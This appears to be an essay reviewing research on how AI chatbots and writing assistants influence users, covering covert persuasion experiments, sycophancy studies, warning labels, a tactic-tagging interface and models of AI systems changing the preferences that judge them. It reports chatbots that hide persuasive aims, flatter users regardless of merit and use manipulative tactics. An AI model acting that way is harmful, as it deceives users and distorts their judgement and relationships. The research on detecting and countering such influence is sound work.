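In the autocomplete experiments, people's opinions shifted noticeably and they mostly missed the bias, while in the eight-week experiment opinions barely shifted and there was a little suspicion. The results are compatible because the participants were doing very different things.

| Experiment | What people did | Shift towards the AI's side |
|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Wrote a post on a set topic with suggestions | About 0.2 standard deviations |
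| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Wrote an essay on a set topic with suggestions | Almost half a point out of five |
| Velez and colleagues, covert | Chatted about anything for eight weeks | 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points out of five |
| Velez and colleagues, open | Had one conversation on a set topic | 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points out of five |

How well covert persuasion works seems to depend most on whether people have to discuss the topic, and a smaller trial on the same chatbot service supports this. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For about half of them, it had secret instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health and never to reveal its aim. For the rest, it gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times as much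 as the covert arguments about basic income. The shift was still 0.10 after three weeks, but by nine weeks it had faded to 0.03, which could be chance. The researchers hadn't registered this trial in advance, and its subject was different, but the chatbot hid its aim in both experiments.

The amount of exposure also differed, and the length of a study is a poor guide to it. Chatbot users saw a few sentences scattered over eight weeks. Essay writers spent minutes with suggestions that nearly all pushed the same way on one question, then answered a survey about it in the same sitting. The people judging faces had the most concentrated exposure, with 300 rounds of the same task and an answer from the program after each one.

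Who writes the words is the hardest of the three differences to assess. Suggestions moved people more than a list of the same arguments did, so taking part in the writing seems to add something. But the trial on social media produced a similar shift to the 2023 autocomplete experiment through conversation alone, so writing can't be essential. It may matter more for whether people notice the influence. The essay writers shifted by almost half a point out of five, about as much as people in the open conversation, yet three quarters of them called their assistant balanced, while people rated the open chatbot as very biased. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the questions and the people differed. The eight-week experiment shows how hard it is for an AI system to be both persuasive and inconspicuous when people are talking about something else, but the comparison counts against reading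 it as proof that an AI system can't be both.

Autocomplete doesn't need to change the subject to steer opinions, as a chatbot might, because it appears when someone is already writing about the death penalty or the local school. But nobody has yet run an eight-week experiment with a biased writing assistant, and most of what people type at work isn't political. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, for one week in September 2026. About 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues of any kind. By comparison, the covert chatbot mentioned basic income in 3.4% of its conversations.

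## Flattery, and whether warnings help

A chatbot that takes its user's side gives the user nothing to disagree with, unlike a writing assistant that argues against the user's opinion. Suppose Ruth has pulled out of a holiday with her sister at short notice, and her sister is furious. Ruth thinks she was probably in the right, but she asks a chatbot whether she did anything wrong. It replies that she did what was best for her, which makes her a little more confident. If someone asked whether the chatbot had changed her mind, she would say no, and in a sense she would be correct, because she still holds the opinion she started with.

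Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with and flatter its user regardless of merit. It can influence a user even when nobody wants the result. The bookshop wanted to sell a saga, but no company gains from a quarrel between Ruth and her sister. A company may still gain if Ruth enjoys the chat and comes back. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, point out that developers train models to satisfy users in the moment, which could reward flattery without anyone intending it. Ruth may therefore not find an ulterior motive if she looks for one.

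### Why agreement adds confidence

Suppose Ruth is 60% sure she was in the right, and an honest friend would side with her 80% of the time if she were right and 40% if she were wrong. If the friend sides with her, she should become 75% sure, because 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and 0.48 is three quarters of their sum. If a second honest friend independently agrees, she should be about 86% sure.

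If a chatbot would have agreed with her whatever she had done, its agreement gives her no information, and she should stay at 60%. If she treats that agreement like a friend's, she reasons sensibly from a false assumption and goes up to 75%. Looking inward wouldn't help her find the error, because the false assumption is about the chatbot.

Batista and Griffiths (2026) make a similar argument about evidence in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. A sycophantic AI, they argue, picks examples that fit the user's hypothesis instead of examples typical of the world, so a rational user becomes strongly committed to a belief with little evidence for it. They tested this by asking people to find a hidden rule about numbers. Of the participants who saw random sequences that fitted the rule, 29.5% found it, compared with 5.9% of those who used an unmodified chatbot. The unmodified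 chatbot behaved much like one instructed to confirm whatever the user guessed, and its users never saw the numbers that would have surprised them.

*CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots encourage emotional attachment, cites a mathematical model by Chandra and others in which sustained sycophancy can lead even an ideally rational user into a spiral of delusion. In the model, warning the user is not enough to prevent this.

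### What flattering advice does

Flattery is common. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Some of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum's users had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that some versions of its GPT-4o model were "overly flattering or agreeable".

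The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a flattering or critical chatbot over eight turns. Afterwards, everyone rated how right they thought they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair things. The table shows the difference in ratings between the flattering and critical versions, in points on a seven-point scale.

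| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply credited to a person or an AI | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. This may be because the flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

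These differences are between flattery and criticism, so they can't show which of the two moved people. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because they found that participants often read "neutral" replies as mild approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, used a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In one experiment, 1,099 people had a single conversation about a conflict, and those with the flattering chatbot blamed the other person no more than those with the neutral one. In another, which lasted three weeks, users of the flattering chatbot felt more certain of their views than users of a chatbot that challenged them, but not significantly more certain than users of the neutral one.

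Much of the effect in the live chats may therefore have come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. If so, Ruth ends her conversation roughly where she would have been without it. But because the chatbot flattered her, she didn't hear the objection a franker adviser would have raised, and she can't tell from the reply that anything is missing.

The three-week study also found effects that built up outside the conversations. Users of the flattering chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). They were also nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for advice as to ask friends and family. A user might notice that she sees less point in calling her sister, but she would be unlikely to connect this with a pleasant chat about her career.

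Flattery may do little harm in other kinds of decisions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found that an ordinary chatbot used measurably sycophantic language, yet on average its advice made people's choices more similar, and more accurate where there was a right answer. A more sycophantic version made choices converge less. An adviser can flatter someone and still tell them something useful, especially about a factual matter. But a chatbot can't look up the answer to Ruth's question about her sister, and it has heard only Ruth's side.

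### How users judge a flatterer

In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated the flattering chatbot's replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, trusted it somewhat more, and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest", although it was only repeating their own view. People who saw their adviser as more objective were also swayed more by it.

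PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes work on political conversations by Steve Rathje and other researchers, who write of people's "blindness to" sycophantic AI. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) found similar blindness when people used two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, for a difficult problem-solving task. The vast majority could not tell the chatbots' styles apart. In interviews, many said they had noticed a difference but put it down to their own prompts, much as people who accepted swapped pictures sometimes blamed themselves for pressing the wrong key. Yet at least 12 participants knew about sycophancy as a general problem. When asked about chatbots in everyday life, they told stories of inconsistent answers from a chatbot trying to agree with them.

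In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) similarly found that people were insensitive to the degree of flattery. They compared an ordinary version of a model with three versions instructed to put accuracy first, be mildly sycophantic or be very sycophantic. When they repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions, the accuracy-first version scored 81.9%, the ordinary version 59.6% and the very sycophantic version 8.7%. Then 200 participants each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. Participants rated the very sycophantic version about the same as the ordinary one for respect, trust and satisfaction. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a modest difference, and a policy discussion gives a chatbot fewer chances to abandon a correct answer than a factual quiz does. But participants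 did notice the accuracy-first version, which they found less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

People can tell when a chatbot agrees with them, so "blindness" may be the wrong word if it means missing the agreement itself. In the three-week study, participants' ratings of how much their chatbot had validated or challenged them matched its instructions. When 500 other people tried unlabeled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one, mostly because they found it the most understanding or the easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. But people seem to miss that the chatbot would have taken their side even if they had been at fault, which they could only learn by seeing how it responds to someone who is in the wrong.

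### The people who catch it

Some users notice the flattery on their own. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, searched the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT for 73 words related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Many of the writers were irritated, including one who complained that ChatGPT opened every answer to a technical question by praising the question.

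Gushing praise is the obvious sign of flattery, but other users ran tests. One proposed bad business ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object, and it supported them all. Another pretended to be a different person. Others put the same prompt to rival chatbots, checked answers against books and search engines, or noticed that ChatGPT reversed its position when they reworded a question. These tests all compare the chatbot's answer with something outside the conversation, and they probably work because users don't have to examine their own minds.

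The posts don't show how many people notice sycophancy, because Noshin and colleagues searched for complaints about it, and people who don't notice it don't complain. The researchers estimate that about 9% of the discussion expressed serious concern, but they got this figure by counting words in posts already selected for the subject. Some posters welcomed the AI's agreement, particularly people who were isolated or dealing with trauma or poor mental health.

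Gushing praise is also an unreliable sign of influence. When Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the replies, warm, informal endorsements and flat, machine-like ones swayed people about equally. A user who has learned to discount "What a brilliant question!" may be less wary when a chatbot says flatly that her actions were reasonable.

### Three warning labels

If people don't recognise flattery on their own, a company could tell them about it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this with 2,610 people, who each discussed a real conflict with the same flattering chatbot for eight turns. One group saw no label. For the others, a banner stayed above the chat throughout:

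- the basic label read "This chatbot is AI, not human";
- the sycophancy label warned, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong";
- the impact label added that this has harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The basic label, the kind recent legislative proposals favour, had no detectable effect on any outcome. The table shows the effects of the other two labels, in standard deviations from the group without a label.

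| | Sycophancy label | Impact label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its competence | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The first four effects are statistically significant and the last two are not. The researchers conclude that labels change how people see a flattering chatbot without reducing its influence, and may therefore give a false sense of protection.

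The evidence for such a gap is weaker than it looks for people's sense of being right. A fall of 0.09 is hardly different from a fall of 0.11, even if only the second is significant, and the data are compatible with the impact label having lowered that sense by as much as 0.20. Even a fall of 0.20 would be modest. The margin of error in the earlier live chats implies that the flattering and critical chatbots left people about 0.6 standard deviations apart, and 0.20 is only a third of that difference. The result for repairing the conflict is firmer, at least for the impact label, because the data rule out an improvement of more than about 0.09.

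Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that the same reply came from a person. Those who thought it came from an AI trusted the source less and rated the advice lower, but the reply swayed them just as much. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues also cite a marketing study in which flattery kept affecting people who recognised it as insincere. A recent study they cite found that warnings did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots cause in political discussions.

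### Why the labels may have failed

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that flattery may work through feelings, such as feeling understood, while a label affects only people's considered opinion of the chatbot. Their data fit this, since neither label made people feel any less understood, validated or cared for. A researcher could test it by adding the sycophancy label to two chatbots that both endorse the user, one warmly and one coldly. If flattery works through feelings, the label should reduce the cold chatbot's influence more. The finding that tone made no difference counts somewhat against this explanation, although even a cold endorsement can make people feel vindicated.

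Perhaps people instead assume the label is about somebody else, as the third-person effect would predict. In that case, a personal demonstration should work even though a general warning doesn't. Before giving Ruth its verdict, the chatbot could show her what it had said to a user who told the same story from her sister's side. If it had sided with that user too, Ruth would have good reason to think her own case was no exception.

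The remaining possibility is that a label makes people feel they understand the system, and so rely on it more readily. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, found that people who rated their own knowledge of AI highly relied more on an assistant that argued against expert recommendations, though they trusted it no more than others did. This is a correlation, and people who rate themselves highly may differ in other ways. To test this explanation, researchers could ask people how well they understand the chatbot before and after they read the label, and check whether those whose confidence rose were swayed more. The labels in the 2026 experiment made people less willing to use the chatbot again, which seems to count against this explanation, but people can take advice from a source they don't intend to use again.

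Another possible reason is that Ruth learns from the label only that the chatbot may agree with her when she is wrong, not whether she is wrong. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the chatbot always agrees and that it is as honest as her friend. Its agreement should still raise her confidence from 60% to about 66%. If she ignores the chatbot altogether, her confidence returns to 60%, which still favours her. The label also gives her no information about how the cancelled holiday looked to her sister. Adding the other person's likely point of view to the warning would show how much this matters, especially if a third group saw that point of view without a warning.

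### Pointing out tactics during the conversation

A much more detailed warning has worked, though against a different kind of influence. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built a chat interface that shows users in real time which manipulative tactics a chatbot is using. They tested it on 488 people who asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. For example, someone who asked about managing money might get a chatbot that nudged them towards high-risk decisions. The chatbot could use 17 tactics, including flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority.

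About half the participants used an ordinary chat window. For the rest, a notice appeared after the chatbot's third reply, warning that the chatbot could be manipulative and naming the kind of pressure in its latest message. From then on, a small tag marked each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users who clicked on a reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, along with the name of the tactic, its possible effect on them and the hidden aim it might serve. They could also open a summary of the whole conversation, laid out like a nutrition label.

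Participants rated a relevant belief from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. Those with the interface moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than those with the ordinary chat window. They also thought the advice was more biased and the chatbot less ethical and less reliable.

In interviews with 12 people who tried an early version, one said they had felt pushed without knowing how, and that the tags made it "more apparent". Others had noticed the chatbot's manipulation without help and got little from the interface, so the researchers made the manipulation subtler for the main experiment. Participants rarely used a permanent side panel of details, so the researchers replaced it with the optional summary. They kept only one compulsory notice because participants thought repeated warnings could become a burden.

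The experiment can't show which part of the interface caused the effect. No group saw only the opening notice, so the tags and explanations may have added a lot or very little. The experiment also didn't include an honest chatbot. A person who learns that her adviser has a hidden aim may reject everything it tells her, including good advice, and that would have counted as success here. Some participants may also have reported less change because the interface had just told them that the chatbot was manipulating them.

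The tags were also unusually accurate. The chatbot chose a tactic before writing each reply, and the interface took the tag from that plan. An outside tool would not have access to the plans of a company's chatbot. When Smith and colleagues had a language model identify the tactics from the text alone, it barely agreed with two human judges, who agreed only moderately with each other. A tool that relied on the text would therefore miss many tactics and flag sentences that contain none, and nobody yet knows how much protection would remain.

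### Knowing about an influence and resisting it

Older research also found that warnings can help. Smith and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which forewarning people, or preparing them with counterarguments, increased their resistance to persuasion by about 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations. But they also cite studies in which people who learned of an adviser's bias gave the advice too much weight, felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted, or recognised manipulation but behaved no differently.

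To resist an influence, a person has to know about it, judge how far it has moved her, and have a view to return to. Participants in the DISARM experiment had started out doubting the belief the chatbot was pushing, so discounting its advice returned them to their doubts, and the interface showed them which sentences to discount. People who were warned that an autocomplete tool was biased had to think of the missing arguments themselves, and the warning did not reduce the tool's effect. Resisting is even harder for a warned user of a flattering chatbot, because the opinion she returns to is the one the chatbot endorsed.

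She may also not want to resist. A default setting, such as a box that a website has already ticked, can work on someone who knows why it is there, because unticking it is a nuisance or because she doesn't mind. Telling her about the default doesn't make it easier to change. The "Sponsored" labels on books may have done little because a reader can accept that a publisher paid for a recommendation and still want the book. A warning can therefore fail even when people are able to resist, so an experimenter would have to ask whether they had wanted to.

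Changing the chatbot avoids most of these problems, because the user doesn't have to correct for flattery it no longer produces. Research published by the UK AI Security Institute found that models are more sycophantic when users make statements than when they ask questions, and that sycophancy increases with how certain the user sounds. Having the model turn a statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. For example, "I was right to cancel" would become "Was it right to cancel?", and Ruth could make that change herself.

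It is less certain whether users would put up with a franker chatbot. In Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, the accuracy-first version changed people's opinions no more often than the other versions did, but it was more likely than the ordinary version to leave them less confident. That may be what good advice should do for someone who starts out overconfident. People also found the accuracy-first version the least satisfying to talk to.

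## Endorsement: whether approving of an induced choice makes it one's own

A shop that steers its customers can reply to critics that the customers are happy. Suppose the bookshop writes to Ruth a month after her train journey and tells her which titles its chatbot favoured, who paid for this, and that she would otherwise have bought the detective story. By then she has finished the saga, loved it, and bought two more books by the same author. She writes back that she is glad it happened.

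Endorsement is approving, on reflection, of a preference or choice one has. The shop could use Ruth's endorsement in an argument like this:

1. Steering wrongs people only by giving them preferences that aren't their own.
2. A preference is a person's own if, knowing the facts, they approve of having it.
3. Ruth knows the facts and approves of her new taste for sagas.
4. So the taste is her own, and the shop did her no wrong.

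Premise 1 is doubtful. If a friend lies about the date of a party to spare you a dreadful evening, you can be glad you missed it and still object to the lie. Premise 2 has more support from philosophers, and most of the debate is about it.

### Approval and the will

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, argued that persons differ from other creatures in caring which of their desires move them to act. Wanting a cigarette is a first-order desire. He called wanting that desire not to move you to smoke a second-order volition. A "wanton" has conflicting desires but doesn't care which of them he acts on. An unwilling addict does care, and he can meaningfully say that the force moving him to take the drug isn't his own (Frankfurt, quoted in lecture notes from Pomona College). A willing addict can't say this, because he has the same craving but is pleased to have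 it.

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin likewise described autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and accept or try to change them. On either view, Ruth's approval of her taste for sagas seems to make it hers.

But neither philosopher fully supports the shop. Frankfurt holds the willing addict responsible for taking the drug but denies that his will is free, because he would take it even if he hated his craving. Frankfurt also thought that a person could feel a lack of freedom on realising that the match between his will and his second-order volitions "is not his own doing". In his early work, Dworkin added a condition of procedural independence, which disqualifies approval produced by means such as hypnosis or manipulation.

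The shop's conclusion goes too far, because a preference can be someone's own even if nobody else was entitled to induce it. Suppose a dealer had secretly put the drug in the addict's coffee until he was hooked. The addict may now welcome the craving and be responsible for what he does about it, but the dealer still wronged him.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's *Nudge* uses people's approval as a test of welfare. It recommends steering people by changing how a choice is presented, such as which option is the default, while leaving every option open. The aim is to make them "better off, as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017) explains in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* that people's own judgements are a good but imperfect test of whether a nudge has improved their lives.

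The test works well for Luke and Ted, two of Sunstein's examples, who both want the result beforehand and welcome it afterwards. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages, and he takes it. Ted has failed to stop smoking, but manages it because he can't bear the pictures of diseased smokers on the packets.

Mary's case is harder. Her health insurance enrols her automatically in a cheap plan with limited cover, and she prefers it. Had it enrolled her in an expensive plan with better cover, she would have preferred that. She would think herself better off either way, so we can't use her approval to decide which default to set. Sunstein accepts this, and writes that some direct enquiry into people's welfare is unavoidable in such cases. He also suggests looking at what informed people choose when they choose actively.

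He still thinks the test is useful because it rules out some nudges. If a cafeteria moved the salads to the front and its customers hated them, the nudge would fail the test. But he concedes that people's approval may not be very comforting when someone has altered their preferences, and he quotes the end of Orwell's *1984*, in which the broken hero loves Big Brother.

Ruth may well resemble Mary. If another publisher had paid for the chatbot to push a book about Antarctic exploration, she might now be reading her third book on the subject. Her enthusiasm shows that the saga wasn't a bad recommendation, but not that the chatbot found the book she would like best.

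### When the steering also produces the approval

Suppose the shop's chatbot talks to Ruth for a year. It makes her want sagas and convinces her that detective stories are shallow and that serious readers outgrow them. When she learns about the steering, she is grateful to have been rescued from her old tastes. She satisfies premise 2, but only because the chatbot also gave her the standard she uses to judge her new desire. Asking whether she approves of that standard doesn't help, since the chatbot could have induced that approval too.

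Debates about free will use a more extreme case, in which someone reprograms all or most of a person's mental states, perhaps by brainwashing or by interfering directly with the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this global manipulation. Most people feel that the victim has lost their free will. Ruth's case requires only one new desire and one new standard that fits it.

Frankfurt later accepted this consequence, arguing that if people identify with the desires they act on, it doesn't matter to their freedom or responsibility how they came to have those desires or to identify with them. This is consistent, but if a person's approval were also enough to clear the manipulator of wrongdoing, the most thorough manipulators would be the hardest to criticise.

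A better reply is that every preference is induced by something. Ruth may have got her love of detective stories from her grandmother's shelves and her ideas about good writing from a teacher. If outside influence disqualified approval, nobody's approval would ever count. The philosopher Scanlon, writing about Frankfurt, suggests that a desire we never freely adopted can still be truly part of us, depending on the part it plays in how we live or how it connects with the other things we want. On this view, Ruth's taste for sagas becomes more her own as she joins a reading group, makes friends there and learns about the periods the books are set in.

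I find nothing in the chatbot's involvement that would prevent this.

 

The reply still doesn't excuse the steerer. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares nudging to a crowded subway car, where passengers are bound to bump into each other. That doesn't justify a man deliberately bumping a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes, so that the rival misses the interview. Similarly, the shop isn't entitled to shape Ruth's tastes for money just because something was bound to shape them. Her grandmother and her teacher also probably disagreed about books, so Ruth could use what she learned from one to question the other, which she can't do when one source supplies both her taste and the standard she judges it by.

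### Sour grapes

People may also approve of what they have because they couldn't get anything else. The political theorist Jon Elster called these adaptive preferences in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox is sincere, and nobody has steered him. But his contentment is a poor reason to keep the grapes out of reach, since he is content only because he can't reach them.

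A chatbot can produce the same effect by controlling which options seem available. If it never mentions a detective story, or says that the good ones have sold out, Ruth may come to feel that she didn't much want one anyway. One way to check is to offer her a good one. If she turns it down, she probably just doesn't like detective stories.

The best defence of adaptive preferences is that adapting is often wise. A violinist who injures her hand and learns to love teaching is better off than one who spends thirty years in mourning, and it would be insulting to tell her that her love of teaching isn't real. Elster distinguished adaptive preferences, which form without the person noticing, from deliberate efforts to want what one can have. The violinist's approval may therefore deserve more weight than that of the fox who decides the grapes he can't reach are sour, even though both have lost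 an option. Their preferences arose in different ways, and we couldn't learn this from hearing either of them say "I'm happy as I am".

### Which judgement to use

Sunstein asks whether his test should use people's judgements before a nudge or after it. In one of his examples, Jonathan used to enjoy phoning friends while driving. Vivid warnings made him stop, and now he can't imagine why anyone would do it. He didn't want the change beforehand but is glad of it now.

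The economist Robert Sugden, replying to Sunstein, thinks a nudge changes the context in which people judge, and that their judgements may depend on that context, so "before" and "after" are the wrong terms. He takes Sunstein's example of Thomas, who agrees to an operation because his doctor dwells on what he could lose by refusing. Shortly before the operation, Thomas might look at a medical website that emphasises the risks and wish he had refused. His judgement differs between the two contexts, so it can't determine which one he should choose in.

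One possible solution is to ask what Thomas would choose with full information and no errors. Sugden doubts that people have such a preference hidden beneath their mistakes. In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, he had argued that the phrase "as judged by themselves" has two readings. One covers many nudges but no longer works as a rejection of paternalism, while the other is more meaningful but covers far fewer.

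Sunstein's side can reply that many judgements don't depend on context. Luke, for example, wants his medicine however anyone puts the question. A doctor could also show Thomas both presentations on different days, and rely on his approval only if he gave it both times. The test would then work for people with stable judgements, but Sunstein's side would have to accept Sugden's point about everyone else. That group probably includes many people who consult chatbots, because they are still undecided.

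### Accepting how a preference arose

The philosopher John Christman proposed looking at a preference's history. On his 1991 account, a person is autonomous with respect to a preference if she didn't resist its development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention. She must also be minimally rational and able to reflect without interference. In a later version, the test is whether she would feel alienated from the preference if she learned where it came from.

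One would then ask Ruth whether she accepts how she came to like sagas, rather than whether she likes them. She might not mind a paid recommendation. But if she learned that the chatbot had noticed she was grieving for her mother and used this to sell her a story about a mother and daughter, she might not want to open the book again. This test also addresses the point that something induces every preference, because most people can learn where their tastes came from without wanting to disown them.

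The test has two weaknesses. First, a chatbot could also steer Ruth's reaction to the history, perhaps by telling her that only naive people mind such things. Christman rules this out by requiring that nothing interfere with her reflection, but then someone has to decide which influences interfere, and that is close to the question the test was meant to answer. Second, people can accept terrible histories, as someone raised to be obedient may do, or reject harmless ones. A man who has loved opera for twenty years might be mortified to learn that he took it up to impress a colleague.

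These are reasons to treat Christman's test as fallible, but the test still uses information that a question about the outcome leaves out. Ruth is unlikely to get that information by introspection, so she would need the shop's instructions to the chatbot and a record of the conversation.

### When an AI changes the preferences that judge it

An AI system trained to earn people's approval can sometimes earn more of it by changing what they approve of. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem mathematically. Developers usually represent what a person wants by one fixed reward function, a rule that scores each thing the AI might do. Carroll and colleagues let the rule vary with the person's cognitive state θ, which includes beliefs, moods and anything else that affects the person's evaluation. *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*,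 *a*, *s*′) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives when the AI takes action *a* and the world goes from state *s* to state *s*′. Because the AI's actions can change θ, they can also change how the person scores those actions.

In their simplest example, the AI can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his natural state, Bob gives 10 points for being left alone and −100 for being shown the theories. But seeing them turns him into a believer, who gives 100 points for more of them and −100 for being left alone. If the AI then leaves him alone, he returns to his natural state. The table shows the sum of his scores over three steps, starting from his natural state.

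| Whose scores count | AI always leaves Bob alone | AI always shows the theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as a believer | −300 | 300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

The natural Bob and the believer rank the two policies in opposite orders. Carroll and colleagues call this normatively ambiguous, because no single policy is best under all the preferences the person could come to have.

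Endorsement after the event corresponds to the last row. Bob approves of his treatment whichever policy the AI follows, just as Mary approves of either health plan. An AI that maximised this final score would turn him into a believer even if it had only one step, because the believer gives 100 points and the natural Bob gives 10. Carroll and colleagues think training chatbots on human ratings may resemble this, since raters judge an answer after it may have already influenced them.

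Scoring each step by Bob's preferences at the time only delays the problem. Over *H* steps, leaving him alone scores 10*H* and showing him the theories scores −100 + 100(*H* − 1), so influencing him scores higher once there are at least three steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a class of cases with two possible states. If the person's long-run average score after the change is higher than any available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to cause the change. All these calculations assume that a point counts the same whether it comes from Bob before or after the change, which is disputed.

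Using only Bob's initial preferences would protect him here. But if he had started as a believer, the AI would try to keep him one, and would even pull him back if he lost interest on his own. This objective protects whatever preferences a person has when training begins.

The same scores fit a case in which the influence seems good. Diana is lying tired on the couch, scrolling through her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She wants it to leave her alone, but once she has exercised, she is glad and wants it to nudge her next time too. Her scores match Bob's, so no formula that uses only the scores can rate the trainer as good and the conspiracy theories as bad.

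Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious. The most cautious objective requires the AI's policy to be at least as good as doing nothing, as judged by the person in every state they could reach. It protects Bob, but it also forbids the trainer to nudge Diana.

The shop's argument can deal with Bob's case, which the formulas can't, because it requires informed approval and Bob's approval rests on false beliefs. But to apply that requirement, someone has to know that the beliefs are false. For matters of taste there may be nothing comparable to check, since Ruth isn't mistaken about anything when she prefers sagas.

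### Writers who preferred the AI's version

There is some evidence on whether people approve of AI influence they say they don't want. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs giving their opinions on three political proposals each. An AI model then wrote a version of each paragraph, based on the writer's paragraph, a list of their reasons, or just a rating of how far they agreed. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed only 23% of the AI's paragraphs, mostly very slightly.

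Writers preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases. In about half of those cases, they said it reflected their opinion better. Yet readers who didn't know who had written what thought the AI's versions made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident. On average, the writers rated the acceptability of seeming more extreme at 35 out of 100, compared with 81 for seeming clearer.

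Röttger and colleagues then tested whether the writers were unaware of these distortions. They recruited 669 new writers and showed some of them pop-up warnings before they edited the AI's paragraph and again before they chose between the two. Some warnings said that AI tends to make "your political opinion seem more extreme". None of the warnings reliably changed how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it.

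This approval came after a warning, but it wasn't fully informed. The warnings described what AI tends to do, and a writer could believe them and still think her own paragraph was fine. The researchers could have informed her properly by showing her how readers had judged both of her paragraphs. Some of the AI's versions may also have been more faithful to the writers' opinions than their own paragraphs were. The researchers measured distortion against what people had written themselves, and someone with strong opinions may write about them timidly.

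Another experiment suggests that the writers were accepting a trade-off. The researchers had software pick, from several AI drafts, the one it predicted would distort the writer's position least. This reduced the exaggeration by more than half, but writers preferred the AI's version in only 49% of cases, down from 59%. The less extreme drafts also did less to make the writers seem clear and confident, an effect people had liked. A writer can approve of a paragraph without approving of everything in it, so a company couldn't cite the 63% as evidence that its users want to sound more extreme.

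### Approval and regret in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. An AI model rated each relevant conversation for its potential to give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements, or take over decisions that should reflect their values. The potential for each was rated severe in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

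The researchers also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. So did conversations in which users seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which users had acted against their own values were rated well below average, partly because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret.

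Some of that regret was about messages Claude had drafted for users to send to partners, former partners and relatives. Users wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The first is very close to what Frankfurt's unwilling addict says about his craving.

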